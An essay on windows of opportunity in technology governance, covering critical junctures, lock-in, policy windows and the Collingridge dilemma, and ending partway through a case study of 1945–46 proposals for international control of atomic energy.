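# Windows of opportunity in the governance of transformative technologies

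## What a governance window is and where the idea comes from

A governance window is a limited period in which an intervention can change a technology's path more, or with less effort, than it could before or afterwards. People appeal to the idea when they argue that a law, a treaty or a technical standard should come now because the same measure would achieve far less in ten years. They are claiming that modest action at the right moment has large and lasting effects, and that it is urgent because the moment will pass.

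Driving on the right is a small example. For some years, carts and other vehicles in France had no settled side of the road. In 1794 Paris introduced an official keep-right rule, and Napoleon's conquests then spread it to Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Germany, Poland and other countries (Capoccia and Kelemen, *The Study of Critical Junctures*, 2007). A rule for carts in one city cost almost nothing to introduce. A government reversing it today would have to rebuild junctions, move signs and deal with a change of side at every border. This is an easy case because left and right work equally well as long as everyone uses the same side. Disputes over technology usually involve options that are not equally good, at a time when nobody can yet tell which is better.

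The idea of a governance window comes from several sources, including research into how political institutions change, the economics of why some techniques outlast their rivals, John Kingdon's study of how subjects reach a government's agenda, and David Collingridge's argument about the control of technology. These sources fit together only loosely, and it is easy to defend one kind of claim with evidence that supports another.

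### Critical junctures

Historical institutionalism is a school of political science that explains present institutions largely by the order of past events. It usually describes institutions as reproducing themselves for long stretches, interrupted now and then by critical junctures. These are short periods when much more is possible and actors' choices are unusually likely to fix a lasting institutional path. Capoccia, in *Critical Junctures*, traces the idea to Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan, who argued in 1967 that the party systems of Western Europe went back to three junctures in each nation's history. Lipset and Rokkan worked backwards from a known outcome, while later scholars tried to start from the juncture and ask which other options the actors had. Anyone who claims that a window is open now has to use the second approach, because the outcome isn't known yet.

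Capoccia and Kelemen define a juncture by comparison. It must be short relative to what it sets in motion, so a decade may count if the outcome comes a century later, but not if it comes the next year. People's choices must also be much more likely to affect the outcome during the juncture than before or after it. Capoccia and Kelemen insist that a juncture is always a juncture *for* a particular institution. A revolution can leave many of a country's institutions unchanged, and a quiet decade can be decisive for one agency or body of law. A juncture also does not have to end in change. Actors may seriously consider an alternative, come close to adopting it, and return to the old arrangement.

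Scholars disagree about how much the choices matter. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in Capoccia's summary, see a juncture as a great shock that magnifies small existing differences between countries, which then diverge. On that view, much of the result is settled before anyone makes a decision. Capoccia contrasts this with Thomas Ertman's study of Britain's Reform Act of 1832. Demand for parliamentary reform had existed among both the public and the elite since the mid-eighteenth century. It rose in years of economic distress and fell in years of war or prosperity, but for decades it did not produce reform. Ertman attributes the change between 1827 and 1835 to a series of decisions by a handful of politicians, above all Peel and Wellington. Other historians see the act as the end of a long build-up of pressure.

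The idea of windows depends on something like Ertman's reading being right at least some of the time. If background conditions decide the outcome, a well-timed intervention has little effect. A gradualist school, associated with Kathleen Thelen, holds that alternating calm and upheaval is often the wrong picture of institutional change. Institutions also change by layering (new rules are added to old ones), conversion (old rules are put to new uses) and drift (rules stay the same while circumstances change). When change happens in these ways, missing one moment matters less, because another chance to add something will come soon.

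### Path dependence and lock-in

A choice made at a juncture matters later only if something holds it in place. Economists studying rival technologies in the 1980s worked out what that might be, and political scientists borrowed their idea. In path dependence, earlier choices or events make some later options easier and others harder. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, complains that many writers use the term more loosely to mean that history matters. He reserves it for processes with increasing returns, in which each step in one direction raises the relative benefit of continuing that way and so makes it harder to turn back. Such a process can end in lock-in, when leaving the present path has become very difficult or impossible, even for a better one.

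Pierson takes the sources of increasing returns from the economics of technology. When set-up costs are large, a firm that has invested in one technique has good reason to keep using it, because further production spreads those costs over more units. People learn by using a system, and what they learn improves that system but not its rivals. Many techniques also become more useful to each user as others adopt them, which economists call a network effect. Cars, for example, brought roads, repair shops and filling stations, which brought more drivers. Pierson groups such cases under coordination, since the gain comes from doing what others do. Expectations add to these effects, because people who fear being stranded with the loser back the option they think will win, which helps it win.

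Railway track shows how long the result can last. Puffert explains in *Path Dependence* that George Stephenson, the British engineer, took the gauge of four feet eight and a half inches from the coal tramways he had worked with near Newcastle, without studying afresh what would suit a modern railway. More than half of the world's railway routes now use his gauge, although engineers have usually favoured something broader. The gauge has outlasted all the original track and rolling stock because rails and wheels wear out at different times, and each replacement has to fit whatever is still in use. Neighbouring companies also wanted trains that could run through onto each other's lines.

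The same policy instrument therefore has different effects at different times. Pierson writes that a given subsidy is more likely to shift the final outcome if it comes early. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, had found that ordinary marginal policy measures cannot always move market shares once they are locked in. This is the strongest theoretical support for the idea of a window.

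It is weaker support than it seems, for at least two reasons. One is that chance may set the path. Arthur illustrated his theory with an imaginary island where cars have just arrived and chance events, such as a driver's reflex or a dog running into traffic, decide which side of the road people drive on. If paths begin this way, nobody can aim for an outcome, so a window is of little use even if it exists. Capoccia and Kelemen, who quote the passage, respond by citing the Paris rule. In politics, some people have far more power than others, and their decisions often matter more than many chance events.

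The other reason is that the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that harmful lock-in happens much. If people can foresee that one technique will be better, and can coordinate, somebody can profit by steering the market towards it, for instance by selling at a loss early and recovering the money later. If switching costs more than it would gain, staying put is the efficient choice. Their best-known critique was of Paul David's argument that the QWERTY keyboard survived because typing schools happened to teach touch typing on it first, while the superior Dvorak layout never caught on. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the experiments behind Dvorak's reputation were dubious, and cited ergonomic studies that put its advantage at two to six per cent at most. Puffert thinks they left David's account of the typing schools largely unanswered. He adds that people lack foresight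 when a technique is new, and David had suggested that lock-in may come before anyone knows what the different paths are worth.

The reply that matters most for rules and treaties is Pierson's, that governments may well not correct their early mistakes even if markets do. Nobody can patent a better institution or raise venture capital against its future benefits, politicians have short horizons, and most political institutions have a built-in bias towards the status quo. That seems right, but it doesn't answer a more awkward objection, which Pierson reports from Paul Krugman's work on trade. Krugman expects good openings for strategic intervention to be infrequent, mainly because governments cannot pick the winner in advance.

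### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon studied why a legislature acts on a proposal in one year and ignores the same proposal in another. His mid-1980s book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, was based on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. It describes three streams that run through government more or less independently.

The problem stream consists of the conditions that officials regard as problems. Officials notice them through routine statistics, complaints about existing programmes, or focusing events. A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm or shock, such as an air crash or a bridge collapse, that draws public and official attention to a problem. The policy stream is the stock of proposals that civil servants, academics, legislative staff and lobbyists draft, criticise and recombine, often for years before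 any politician asks for them. The politics stream consists of public mood, elections, changes of administration and the campaigns of organised interests.

A policy window is a period in which political conditions allow a government to adopt a rule. In Kingdon's account, a change in the problem stream or the politics stream opens the window, but little happens unless someone joins both to the third stream, policy proposals. Kingdon calls this person a policy entrepreneur: someone inside or outside government who has put time, money or reputation into a proposal and waits for a problem to attach it to. The proposal therefore often exists before the problem that justifies it. A focusing event, such as a disaster, can make ministers want to act within days, and they will then use whatever draft is available. Kingdon doubted that such events could carry an issue far by themselves. He also thought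 that windows close quickly, because attention moves on, the officials who cared leave their posts, or everyone comes to feel that the matter has been dealt with.

Capoccia and Kelemen list Kingdon's book among the many works that apply juncture thinking, in its case to agenda setting. The two ideas overlap only partly. Kingdon explained how proposals get a hearing and a chance of passage. A law passed during a policy window may still turn out to be trivial or unenforceable, or the next government may repeal it.

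### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology studies, focused on when a technology's effects become known. *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) describes what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are unknown, but by the time they are known, "control has become costly and slow". He called this later condition entrenchment, which is close to what economists call lock-in.

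Collingridge held that in the early period too little is known about a technology's harms to justify controlling it, so rules are easiest to introduce when they are most likely to be wrong. The dilemma is therefore not by itself an argument for acting early, though people often quote it as one. Collingridge also rejected better forecasting as a way out. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he took error to be an unavoidable part of human judgement and asked how a society could keep the consequences of its mistakes bearable.

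Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that people can correct. Genus and Stirling explain his criteria in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). A decision is easy to control when its "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy if it proves mistaken, is low. Where that cost is unknown, the option with low fixed costs is safer because less money is lost if it fails. He favoured keeping several technical options open at once, and preferred many small units to a few very large ones because they leave more flexibility. He treated long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure as warning signs, and found them in nuclear power, system-built high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

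He also described how planners persuade themselves to choose inflexible options, a process he called the hedging circle. Electricity planners fear a shortage, so they forecast demand generously and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers use more because supply is plentiful, which makes the forecast look right. Smaller, decentralised supply and energy saving then seem riskier, although they would have been much easier to reverse.

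Genus and Stirling reviewed writing on responsible innovation, a field concerned with how society steers research. They found that writers in the field often cite the dilemma but tend not to engage deeply with the argument around it. They base this judgement on reading the literature, not on a count, and they acknowledge that the more detailed accounts discuss correctability. Writers tend to leave out the other parts of the remedy, which are keeping options open, the hedging circle, the preference for small steps, and the suspicion of experts who have a stake in the technology they assess. The omission matters because the remedy changes the purpose of an early window. The window looks like the last chance to choose the right path if one considers only the dilemma, but the remedy makes it a chance to avoid closing paths off before anyone knows which is right. A government can do that without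 being good at prediction.

Collingridge's answer has limits, some of which Genus and Stirling point out. Small, reversible steps are poorly suited to problems such as climate change that seem to call for fast and sweeping action. He also never said how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people would get a say against powerful interests. And a promise to correct mistakes afterwards is of little use when the feared harm is irreversible.

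### Two windows that need not coincide

A technical window is a period in which a rule could still be enforced and work as intended if a government adopted it. This idea is absent from Kingdon's streams model but central to the economics of lock-in. The policy window opens and closes with elections, scandals and disasters, whereas the technical window depends on how much people have invested, how far the technique has spread and how many others would have to change at the same time.

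The history of Stephenson's railway gauge shows that the technical window for a rule can be wide open before there is much demand for one. Around 1830, a rule requiring a broader gauge would have applied to very few miles of railway. But hardly anyone had reason to ask for it, since different gauges cause trouble only when separate lines meet. Two generations later, a parliament that wanted a broader gauge could have found plenty of engineers to recommend it. By then, however, a company that converted alone would have cut itself off from traffic on neighbouring lines. Parliament could still have passed a law, but every new mile of track had raised the cost of conversion.

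A warning that the window is closing can therefore mean either that a sympathetic minister is about to leave office or that the technology is about to spread too widely to control. A campaigner who misses the first kind of window, a policy window, may do better to improve the draft while waiting for another sympathetic minister. Waiting doesn't help once the second kind, the technical window, has shut. A later disaster may then open a policy window, but the rules it makes possible would no longer do much.

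Anyone who claims that a window existed, whether in 1946 or 2026, should be able to answer three questions. Could a government, or enough governments together, have adopted a rule at the time, given who held power and which proposals were ready? Would the rule have worked, given how far the technology had already spread and who could have evaded it? Would it have lasted after attention moved elsewhere, because enough people had come to depend on it or because it had become hard to undo?

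## How analysts try to recognise a window

Scholars are much better at finding windows in the past than in the present. Their methods are still useful for judging the present, because they show what a minister or campaigner would have to know, or guess, to be sure a window was open.

### Measuring a past juncture

Two historians can each make a convincing case that a different moment set an institution on its path. Capoccia and Kelemen wanted a way to compare such claims. From their definition, in which a juncture is short and choices count for more than usual, they draw two measures of how critical it was. The probability jump is the rise in the likelihood of the eventual outcome, with extra weight if that outcome was close to certain afterwards. Temporal leverage compares how long the juncture's effects ran with how long the juncture itself lasted. Together they give a score:

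score = (P₁ − P₀) × 1/(1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁/T₀)

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture, T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome, and ln is the natural logarithm. The middle term equals 1 if the outcome became certain and shrinks as P₁ falls. Capoccia and Kelemen take the logarithm of the time ratio because otherwise the most distant events would always score highest, even if they had barely changed the odds.

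Suppose, with invented numbers, that a two-year treaty negotiation raises the chance of a lasting inspection system from 0.1 to 0.6, and that the system is in place twenty years after the talks end. The jump is 0.5, the middle term is about 0.66 and ln(20/2) is about 2.3, so the score is about 0.76. Suppose also that a month-long parliamentary session, three months before the system starts work, raises the chance from 0.9 to 0.95. The session may have felt more dramatic than the negotiation, but little was left to decide by then, and it scores about 0.05.

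The score depends heavily on where the historian puts the boundaries. If the historian counts only the last month of the negotiation, T₀ drops from 24 months to one and the score rises from 0.76 to about 1.8, with no new evidence about the treaty. The probabilities are guesses too. Capoccia and Kelemen don't expect anyone to calculate scores for real cases. They offer the formula to make explicit what historians already do when they argue over which moment mattered, and it works well enough for that. It doesn't help people living through the events, because they would have to forecast both P₁ and T₁.

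Their example of a juncture that scores highly on both measures is January 1933 in Germany, as the historian Henry Turner reconstructed it. Turner thought that a return to full democracy was no longer possible by then, but that a military regime was still a real alternative to a Nazi one. About a dozen people made the choice, and he judged that they were free to decide either way. The regime that resulted from that month's decisions lasted twelve years.

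Capoccia and Kelemen's other example is more awkward for anyone who hopes to recognise a window while it is open. European law came to work much like a federal constitution, and most people who look for the turning point pick two famous rulings by the European Court of Justice. In 1963 and 1964 the court held that European law gives individuals rights they can use in national courts, and that it overrides conflicting national law. Capoccia and Kelemen give these rulings a low rating as turning points. The court had a standing motive to claim such powers and a steady supply of cases, so it could well have claimed them later, and the doctrines were not settled across the member states until 1979.

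They rate Article 177 of the 1958 Treaty of Rome much higher. It let national courts ask the European court how to interpret European law, which brought the court a flow of cases and gave it allies among national judges. A low-level German customs official had suggested the provision during the treaty negotiations, and the governments that agreed to it did not foresee what it would do. If this reading is right, nobody at the negotiations recognised the decisive moment.

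### What opens a juncture and what happens inside it

Analysts cannot tell from a score why choices mattered more for a while. *The Causal Logic of Critical Junctures* (Soifer 2010, a working paper later published as an article) separates two kinds of cause. Permissive conditions loosen the usual constraints, so that individual decisions or chance events can have more effect. Productive conditions operate while the constraints are loose and send different countries or institutions in different directions. The result is a critical juncture only if something reinforces those directions after the constraints return.

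In Germany in 1933, the social and political crisis was the permissive condition because it made the decisions of a few politicians far more consequential than they would have been in a stable country. The bargains that put Hitler in office were the productive condition. Kingdon's policy windows divide in a similar way. A disaster or a change of government makes policy change possible, and a ready proposal with someone to push it determines what that change is.

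The distinction helps an observer at the time because permissive conditions, such as the fall of a government or the failure of a bank, are often visible. But they don't produce change on their own, and they are a poor guide to its direction. Capoccia lists several ways favourable background conditions can mislead. Politicians may never mobilise the groups that would support a reform, the reform may fail narrowly, or bargaining may end in an arrangement that none of the parties wanted.

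Scholars disagree about how much room for choice a juncture needs. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on critical junctures, Collier and Munck (2022) describe a proposal by Rachel Beatty Riedl and Kenneth Roberts to recognise two types. People's choices mostly determine the outcome of a generative juncture, while the outcome of an activating juncture depends mostly on existing conditions that a shock sets off. By Capoccia's account, Soifer takes no side on whether choices or prior conditions matter more. The distinction matters greatly to someone deciding whether to intervene, because an activating juncture may bring sweeping change that hardly anyone could have redirected.

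### Whether a juncture has to leave anything behind

Capoccia and Kelemen count a juncture as critical even if the old arrangement narrowly survived, which they call a near miss. This is why their formula uses the lowest probability during the juncture as well as before it. If an old rule's chance of survival falls from 95 per cent to 40 per cent in a crisis and then recovers to 95, a comparison of before and after shows no change. The rise from the low point shows that the rule's survival depended heavily on what people did during the crisis.

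Collier and Munck defend an older view that critical junctures are large, rapid changes that leave an enduring legacy. In *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, his review of the collection, Fioretos writes that a juncture that leaves no meaningful legacy of change was not critical. Sidney Tarrow's chapter in the collection shows how much this rule excludes by comparing the protests of the late 1960s in France, Italy and the United States. The French upheaval was the most explosive, but a conservative reaction reversed most of its changes, and it left less lasting change than the calmer episodes in the other two countries.

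Requiring a clear break with lasting effects gives historians a place to stop when they trace an institution's origins. Every event has earlier causes, so they could otherwise keep going back forever. The requirement also prevents people from calling every dramatic year a turning point.

Nobody can establish that a juncture is happening while it happens, because a juncture is identified by its legacy, which lies in the future. Even a legacy that looks solid after five years may be gone after fifteen. Kenneth Roberts faced this problem when studying how the market reforms of the 1990s had changed party systems in Latin America. He had to recast his argument several times over several years, because the contrast between countries became visible only when left-wing parties began winning elections across the region in the early 2000s. When his book came out in 2014, he still called the conclusion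 tentative.

Timothy Scully's chapter on Chile illustrates the risk of mistaking an upheaval for a juncture. Scully concludes that a viable political centre survived the Pinochet dictatorship of 1973 to 1990, though one might have expected the dictatorship to destroy the strong centre that had long set Chile's party system apart.

One contributor, Taylor Boas, thinks it may be impossible to show that the legacy of a recent event will endure, although early evidence can rule out some claims. Another, Samuel Handlin, is more optimistic and argues that scholars can test rival hypotheses against each other before the outcome is clear, though only after some time has passed. Someone in the middle of events can still offer a hypothesis. *Introduction to Symposium on Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies* (2017) treats the whole framework as a set of hypotheses that may or may not fit a given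 case.

Capoccia and Kelemen's version seems better for deciding whether to act, because it depends on what people could choose now, which a minister can at least try to assess. But it is also easier to abuse, because people who ran a losing campaign can always claim afterwards that they came close.

### Testing what might have happened

Capoccia and Kelemen guard against such claims with a strict form of counterfactual reasoning, which means working out what would have followed if people had decided differently. They borrow what other scholars call the minimal-rewrite rule, which is to change as little of history as possible. The alternative must have been available, and people must have considered it and only narrowly rejected it. The supposed consequence should come soon enough that not too many other things would have changed in the meantime. The alternative should also make sense in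 theory, as something actors with those interests might well have chosen.

Judging whether events could have gone differently requires less speculation than one might expect, because cabinet minutes, letters and drafts often record rejected options as fully as adopted ones. A historian can find out who had the power to decide, what options they had before them and how much support each had. In his study of Germany, Turner uses this kind of evidence to argue that a military regime could have lasted. He points to the army's control over public order, the hostility to Hitler among many officers and the Nazi party's falling vote.

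The first few steps after a hypothetical decision are usually the most believable. Each later step needs its own argument, and cases with one or two decision-makers are much easier to analyse than those in which dozens of governments and companies react to one another. Comparison with another country can help, because that country may have actually made the choice being imagined. Capoccia and Kelemen warn that if the second country acted later, its leaders may have learned from the first, which would mean the two cases are not independent.

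David Waldner, also in Collier and Munck's collection, raises a different problem. Sometimes one cause produces both the supposed turning point and the later outcome. Suppose that rising public alarm leads a parliament to pass a safety law and also leads manufacturers to improve their products. The law will look decisive even if the products would have improved without it. A close reconstruction of how the law was passed would not reveal the problem. Waldner thinks researchers in this tradition have largely ignored it.

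Researchers can make a similar mistake when they choose their cases. Someone who wants to know how crises lead to regulation will tend to collect crises that led to regulation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a researcher finds ten such crises and that a draft law was ready before each one. Having a draft ready would seem to explain why the laws passed. But if there were also forty crises in which a draft was ready and no law followed, a ready draft led to a law only one time in five. Statisticians call this mistake selection on the outcome, and avoiding it is the strongest practical reason for studying near misses, whether or not one calls them critical junctures.

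Capoccia's work on Europe between the wars included democracies that survived their crises as well as those that collapsed, so he could see which decisions separated the two groups. The familiar examples of windows in technology policy are well known because action followed, so writing on the subject would benefit from more comparisons with cases where none did.

### Looking for a window in advance

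Acting in time requires evidence before the outcome, and one approach is to choose warning signs in advance. Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone (2021) proposed a way to do this for AI in *Artificial Canaries*. The title refers to the birds that miners took underground because bad air affected them before it affected people. The procedure starts with an important future development, such as a harmful use of language models. Experts list the milestones that might come before it and say which depend on others. The researchers then draw a graph with an arrow from each milestone to whatever it makes possible. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a good canary, because reaching it would bring many other developments closer.

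Cremer and Whittlestone wanted these warning signs to help officials monitor progress and to give the public time to take part in decisions. Under their method, experts must say in advance what would count as a warning, which makes it harder to reinterpret events afterwards. But the method relies on the experts' graph being roughly right. If engineers reach the final development by a route that isn't on the graph, the signs will give no warning.

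An accurate warning of technical progress may still not identify a window. Capoccia and Kelemen distinguish a critical juncture from a tipping point, at which a slowly growing cause crosses a threshold and brings rapid change. Pressure builds steadily before a tipping point, and there may be no short period when decisions matter much more than they did earlier. A warning can show that a threshold is near, but not whether a rule adopted now would work better than one adopted two years earlier or later, or whether any parliament would pass it.

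Warnings are harder to use when the event is rare, and Capoccia and Kelemen regard junctures as rare events in the life of an institution. Suppose that a window opens in five years out of a hundred, and that an indicator gives a warning in 80 per cent of those years but also in 20 per cent of the others. Over the century it will correctly flag four window years and wrongly flag nineteen ordinary ones. Fewer than one warning in five is right, even though the indicator is fairly good. These numbers are also invented, but the same problem exists for any rare event.

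Scenario planners write several different accounts of the future, rather than a single forecast, and ask which decisions would make sense in each. The best-known success story comes from the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. In *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead*, Pierre Wack (1985) described how his planning group had prepared the company's managers for a sharp rise in the oil price before the shock of 1973. Shell's planners did see something important early, but Wack was describing his own team's success, and the case was selected on its outcome, since it is well known because the price did rise. Shell also had only to adapt to the change, whereas a government looking for a window has to find a moment when it can alter the course of events.

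A more modest approach is to ask how hard a step would be to undo. Collingridge asked this about the cost of controlling a technology, and people now ask it about advanced AI. An analyst only needs to track the costs of switching as they grow, without knowing which technology will turn out best or even what harm it may do. In the 1830s, for example, anybody could have counted the miles of railway already built to Stephenson's gauge.

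Reversibility is the most promising guide to a technical window, though it shows that the window is closing more reliably than it shows when it will close. A step may become harder to reverse for decades before reversal is impractical, and political will can change what counts as impractical. Reversibility is almost no help in identifying the policy window. A step can also be hard to reverse without being a mistake, such as a country's choice to drive on the right.

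### The most influential time in history

Some philosophers have argued about windows on the scale of human history. Derek Parfit wrote that we live during "the hinge of history", meaning that the next few centuries will decide whether humanity survives and flourishes. William MacAskill (2020) tried to make this claim precise in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* He measures a time's influence by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly at that time, rather than investing them for later. One time is more influential than another if someone who cares about the long-term future would prefer to give an extra unit of resources to a like-minded person living in the first than in the second.

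MacAskill offers two arguments against the idea that the present is the most influential time of all. The simpler one is that if civilisation lasts a million years, it will contain 10,000 centuries, so without further information the chance that any given century is the most influential is one in 10,000. Only extraordinarily strong evidence could make the claim likely. He considers the usual evidence, such as the risk of nuclear war and the prospect that advanced AI could fix some group's values in place, and does not find it strong enough.

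His other argument is based on a historical trend. People today understand the world far better than people did in 1600 and have more ways to affect it. If the trend continues, people in later centuries will be better placed than anyone now alive, which is a reason to save resources for them.

Toby Ord, responding to a version MacAskill posted online in 2019, objected to giving every century the same starting odds. He argued that the odds should favour early centuries, because extinction or a political settlement that lasts forever can happen only once, and much less is left to influence afterwards. In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (2023), Andreas Mogensen criticised both of MacAskill's arguments and found important ambiguities in the definition.

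Other replies argue from how unusual the present is. Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *This Can't Go On*, calculated that if the world economy kept growing at two per cent a year, in about 8,200 years it would have to contain several economies the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy. Growth at the recent pace must therefore be a brief episode. MacAskill gives some weight to arguments from rapid growth, but not enough to change his conclusion. A period can be unusual without being the best time to influence the future, and the remaining disagreement is over whether the present is both.

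Ord's objection is a strong argument against giving every century equal odds, but it doesn't establish how far the odds should shift. That depends on whether people think permanent outcomes are likely soon, which is much of what they were already arguing about.

The debate has only limited bearing on ordinary governance windows. A regulator who thinks the next two years are the best time to set a licensing rule is making no claim about other centuries. There can be thousands of windows, each for a particular institution. MacAskill's point about trends still applies on a smaller scale, because next year's regulator will usually know more. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how fast the technology is spreading and how much harm an early mistake would do.

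### How good is the evidence?

There is very little evidence that any of these methods has identified a governance window before it closed. Cremer and Whittlestone illustrated how to choose canaries, which shows that the procedure can be carried out but not that its warnings are accurate. Wack's account of Shell describes a company preparing for a price rise, not a governance window. Research on critical junctures mostly identifies them in hindsight, and scholars disagree about how soon after an event a claim can be tested. None of these sources provides a list of predicted windows that includes both correct and incorrect predictions.

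Analysts could begin by publishing dated claims about a window, for example, that a rule could pass before the next election and that enforcing it would cost twice as much after a certain number of firms had adopted the technology. Forecasters already score predictions like the first, and an accountant could later check the second. Showing that acting inside the window made a difference would still require a counterfactual, because nobody can observe the same country in the same years without the rule.

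## International control of atomic energy, 1945–1946

In August 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs, and for the next four years no other country had one. Many American scientists and some officials thought this monopoly gave governments a short time to prevent an arms race. Five consultants to the State Department made this argument in March 1946 in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). They urged the country to find a workable plan before a race that had already begun gathered "such momentum that it cannot be stopped". They expected the American position to change profoundly within five to twenty years, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb less than three and a half years after the report.

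People at the time believed that a window was open, and they expected the American monopoly to last longer than it did. It is harder to say whether there ever was a window. Diplomacy had at least begun. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that they wanted international control, meaning some kind of international regulation of atomic weapons and the materials and industry used to produce them. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on the subject, and the General Assembly set it up in January 1946.

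### An authority that would own the mines

Most early proposals would have outlawed the bomb and sent inspectors to check that nobody was making one. The five consultants began with that idea but gave it up. David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity agency, chaired the group. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, supplied most of the physics, and the other three were company executives. They reported to a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, so their plan became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

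Barnard and colleagues thought inspection would be difficult because a country takes many of the same steps whether it wants electricity or bombs, so an inspector would have to work out what the operators intended. They cited an estimate that a single plant for separating uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments and keep track of where scientists worked. They doubted that good engineers would take such a dreary job, and they expected an inspectorate that did no research of its own to fall behind the people it was watching.

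The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would do the dangerous work itself. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate every plant capable of making material for bombs. It alone would do research on atomic explosives. Governments and companies could still use radioactive tracers, build small research reactors and, later, run power reactors on fuel leased from the Authority. The scheme depended on the fact that no chain reaction was possible without uranium, rich deposits of which seemed to be confined to a limited number of places.

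Ownership would make the inspectors' job much simpler. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority could not have defended its plants against the army of the country they stood in, so the consultants wanted them spread among several countries. A government that seized the plants on its own soil would face rivals with similar plants on theirs. The plan could not rule out a nuclear war, but it would give other countries warning and time to respond.

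One weak technical assumption was that the leased fuel could be "denatured", or mixed with another isotope that made it unsuitable for explosives. The consultants admitted that a country could remove the added isotope with a large effort, and thought it might take two or three years to turn the fuel from one power reactor into a few bombs. People soon questioned this assumption after the State Department published the report on 28 March. General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, called in its leading scientists to assess how much safety denaturing offered, according to a Department of State press release of 9 April, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a study of the episode for lessons about AI, Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the hope placed in denaturing was misguided and that people could plausibly have seen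 this at the time.

### Baruch's terms and Gromyko's

In March 1946 President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to represent the United States on the UN commission, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's plan and got the power to change it. On 14 June he told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005).

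Baruch kept the Authority but left mining and refining largely to private industry. He also demanded swift and certain punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and wanted to bar Security Council members from using their vetoes in atomic matters. The original plan had relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the episode.

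Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, offered a plan that began with disarmament. Countries would ban atomic weapons and, within three months of the treaty taking effect, destroy all existing ones, which only the United States had. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed most seriously about the order of events. Under the American plan, a survey of uranium resources came first and the United States gave up its bombs last. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union was being asked to show its only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, before the United States decided whether to go on playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have collected the information and then withdrawn.

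Baruch was not the only one to blame, because the consultants had also put control of raw materials first and had set no date for ending American bomb production. They argued that the later stages could not work until the Authority controlled the uranium, and pointed out that the United States would still have its plants if the plan collapsed halfway. Acheson's committee also saw a risk to the United States, estimating that the information needed just to hold the talks might save a capable rival up to a year in a five-year bomb programme.

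The American and Soviet governments disagreed almost as sharply about inspection. International surveyors would have needed access to Soviet territory, and Stalin opposed such foreign missions. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any controlling organisation to be American in practice, because the United States and its allies dominated the UN.

The veto was probably the least important issue in the dispute, although it received the most publicity. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought Baruch's fight over it was pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and a vote in the Security Council would not settle that. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was vital, which made it hard for him to compromise.

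At the end of December 1946, ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Everyone understood the abstentions as a veto, since control without the Soviet Union was pointless. Diplomats kept arguing until the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) argues that this test closed the window for a central authority.

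### Why it looks like a real window

There was less atomic technology to control in 1945 and 1946 than at any later time. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the United States had about seven bombs at the end of 1946, and it made them at a handful of sites. Nobody had yet built a nuclear power station, so no electricity company was committed to a particular reactor design. By 1949 the world had more than a hundred atomic bombs, and ten years later the two superpowers together had over ten thousand warheads.

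The political conditions were unusual too. Governments had just founded the United Nations, and after two world wars many people thought that ordinary diplomacy had failed. Atomic scientists had great prestige, and around thirty of them went to Washington in late 1945 to lobby. In a poll that October, 67 per cent of Americans wanted the major powers to agree never to use atomic bombs in war. But only 17 per cent favoured control through the Security Council, and in September about 70 per cent had opposed sharing the secret of the bomb. Even so, the only country with the weapon officially offered to give it up eventually, as part of a proposal more intrusive than any government had made for other armaments.

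Individual choices and bad information also strongly influenced American policy, which suggests that it could have gone differently. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, and he persuaded Truman that the monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime science policy, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet test came just over four years after the first American one. Secrecy rules prevented Bush, Conant and others from properly challenging Groves. A president who expected to lose the monopoly by 1949 would have had a better reason to trade it away while it still had value.

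### Why it may never have been open

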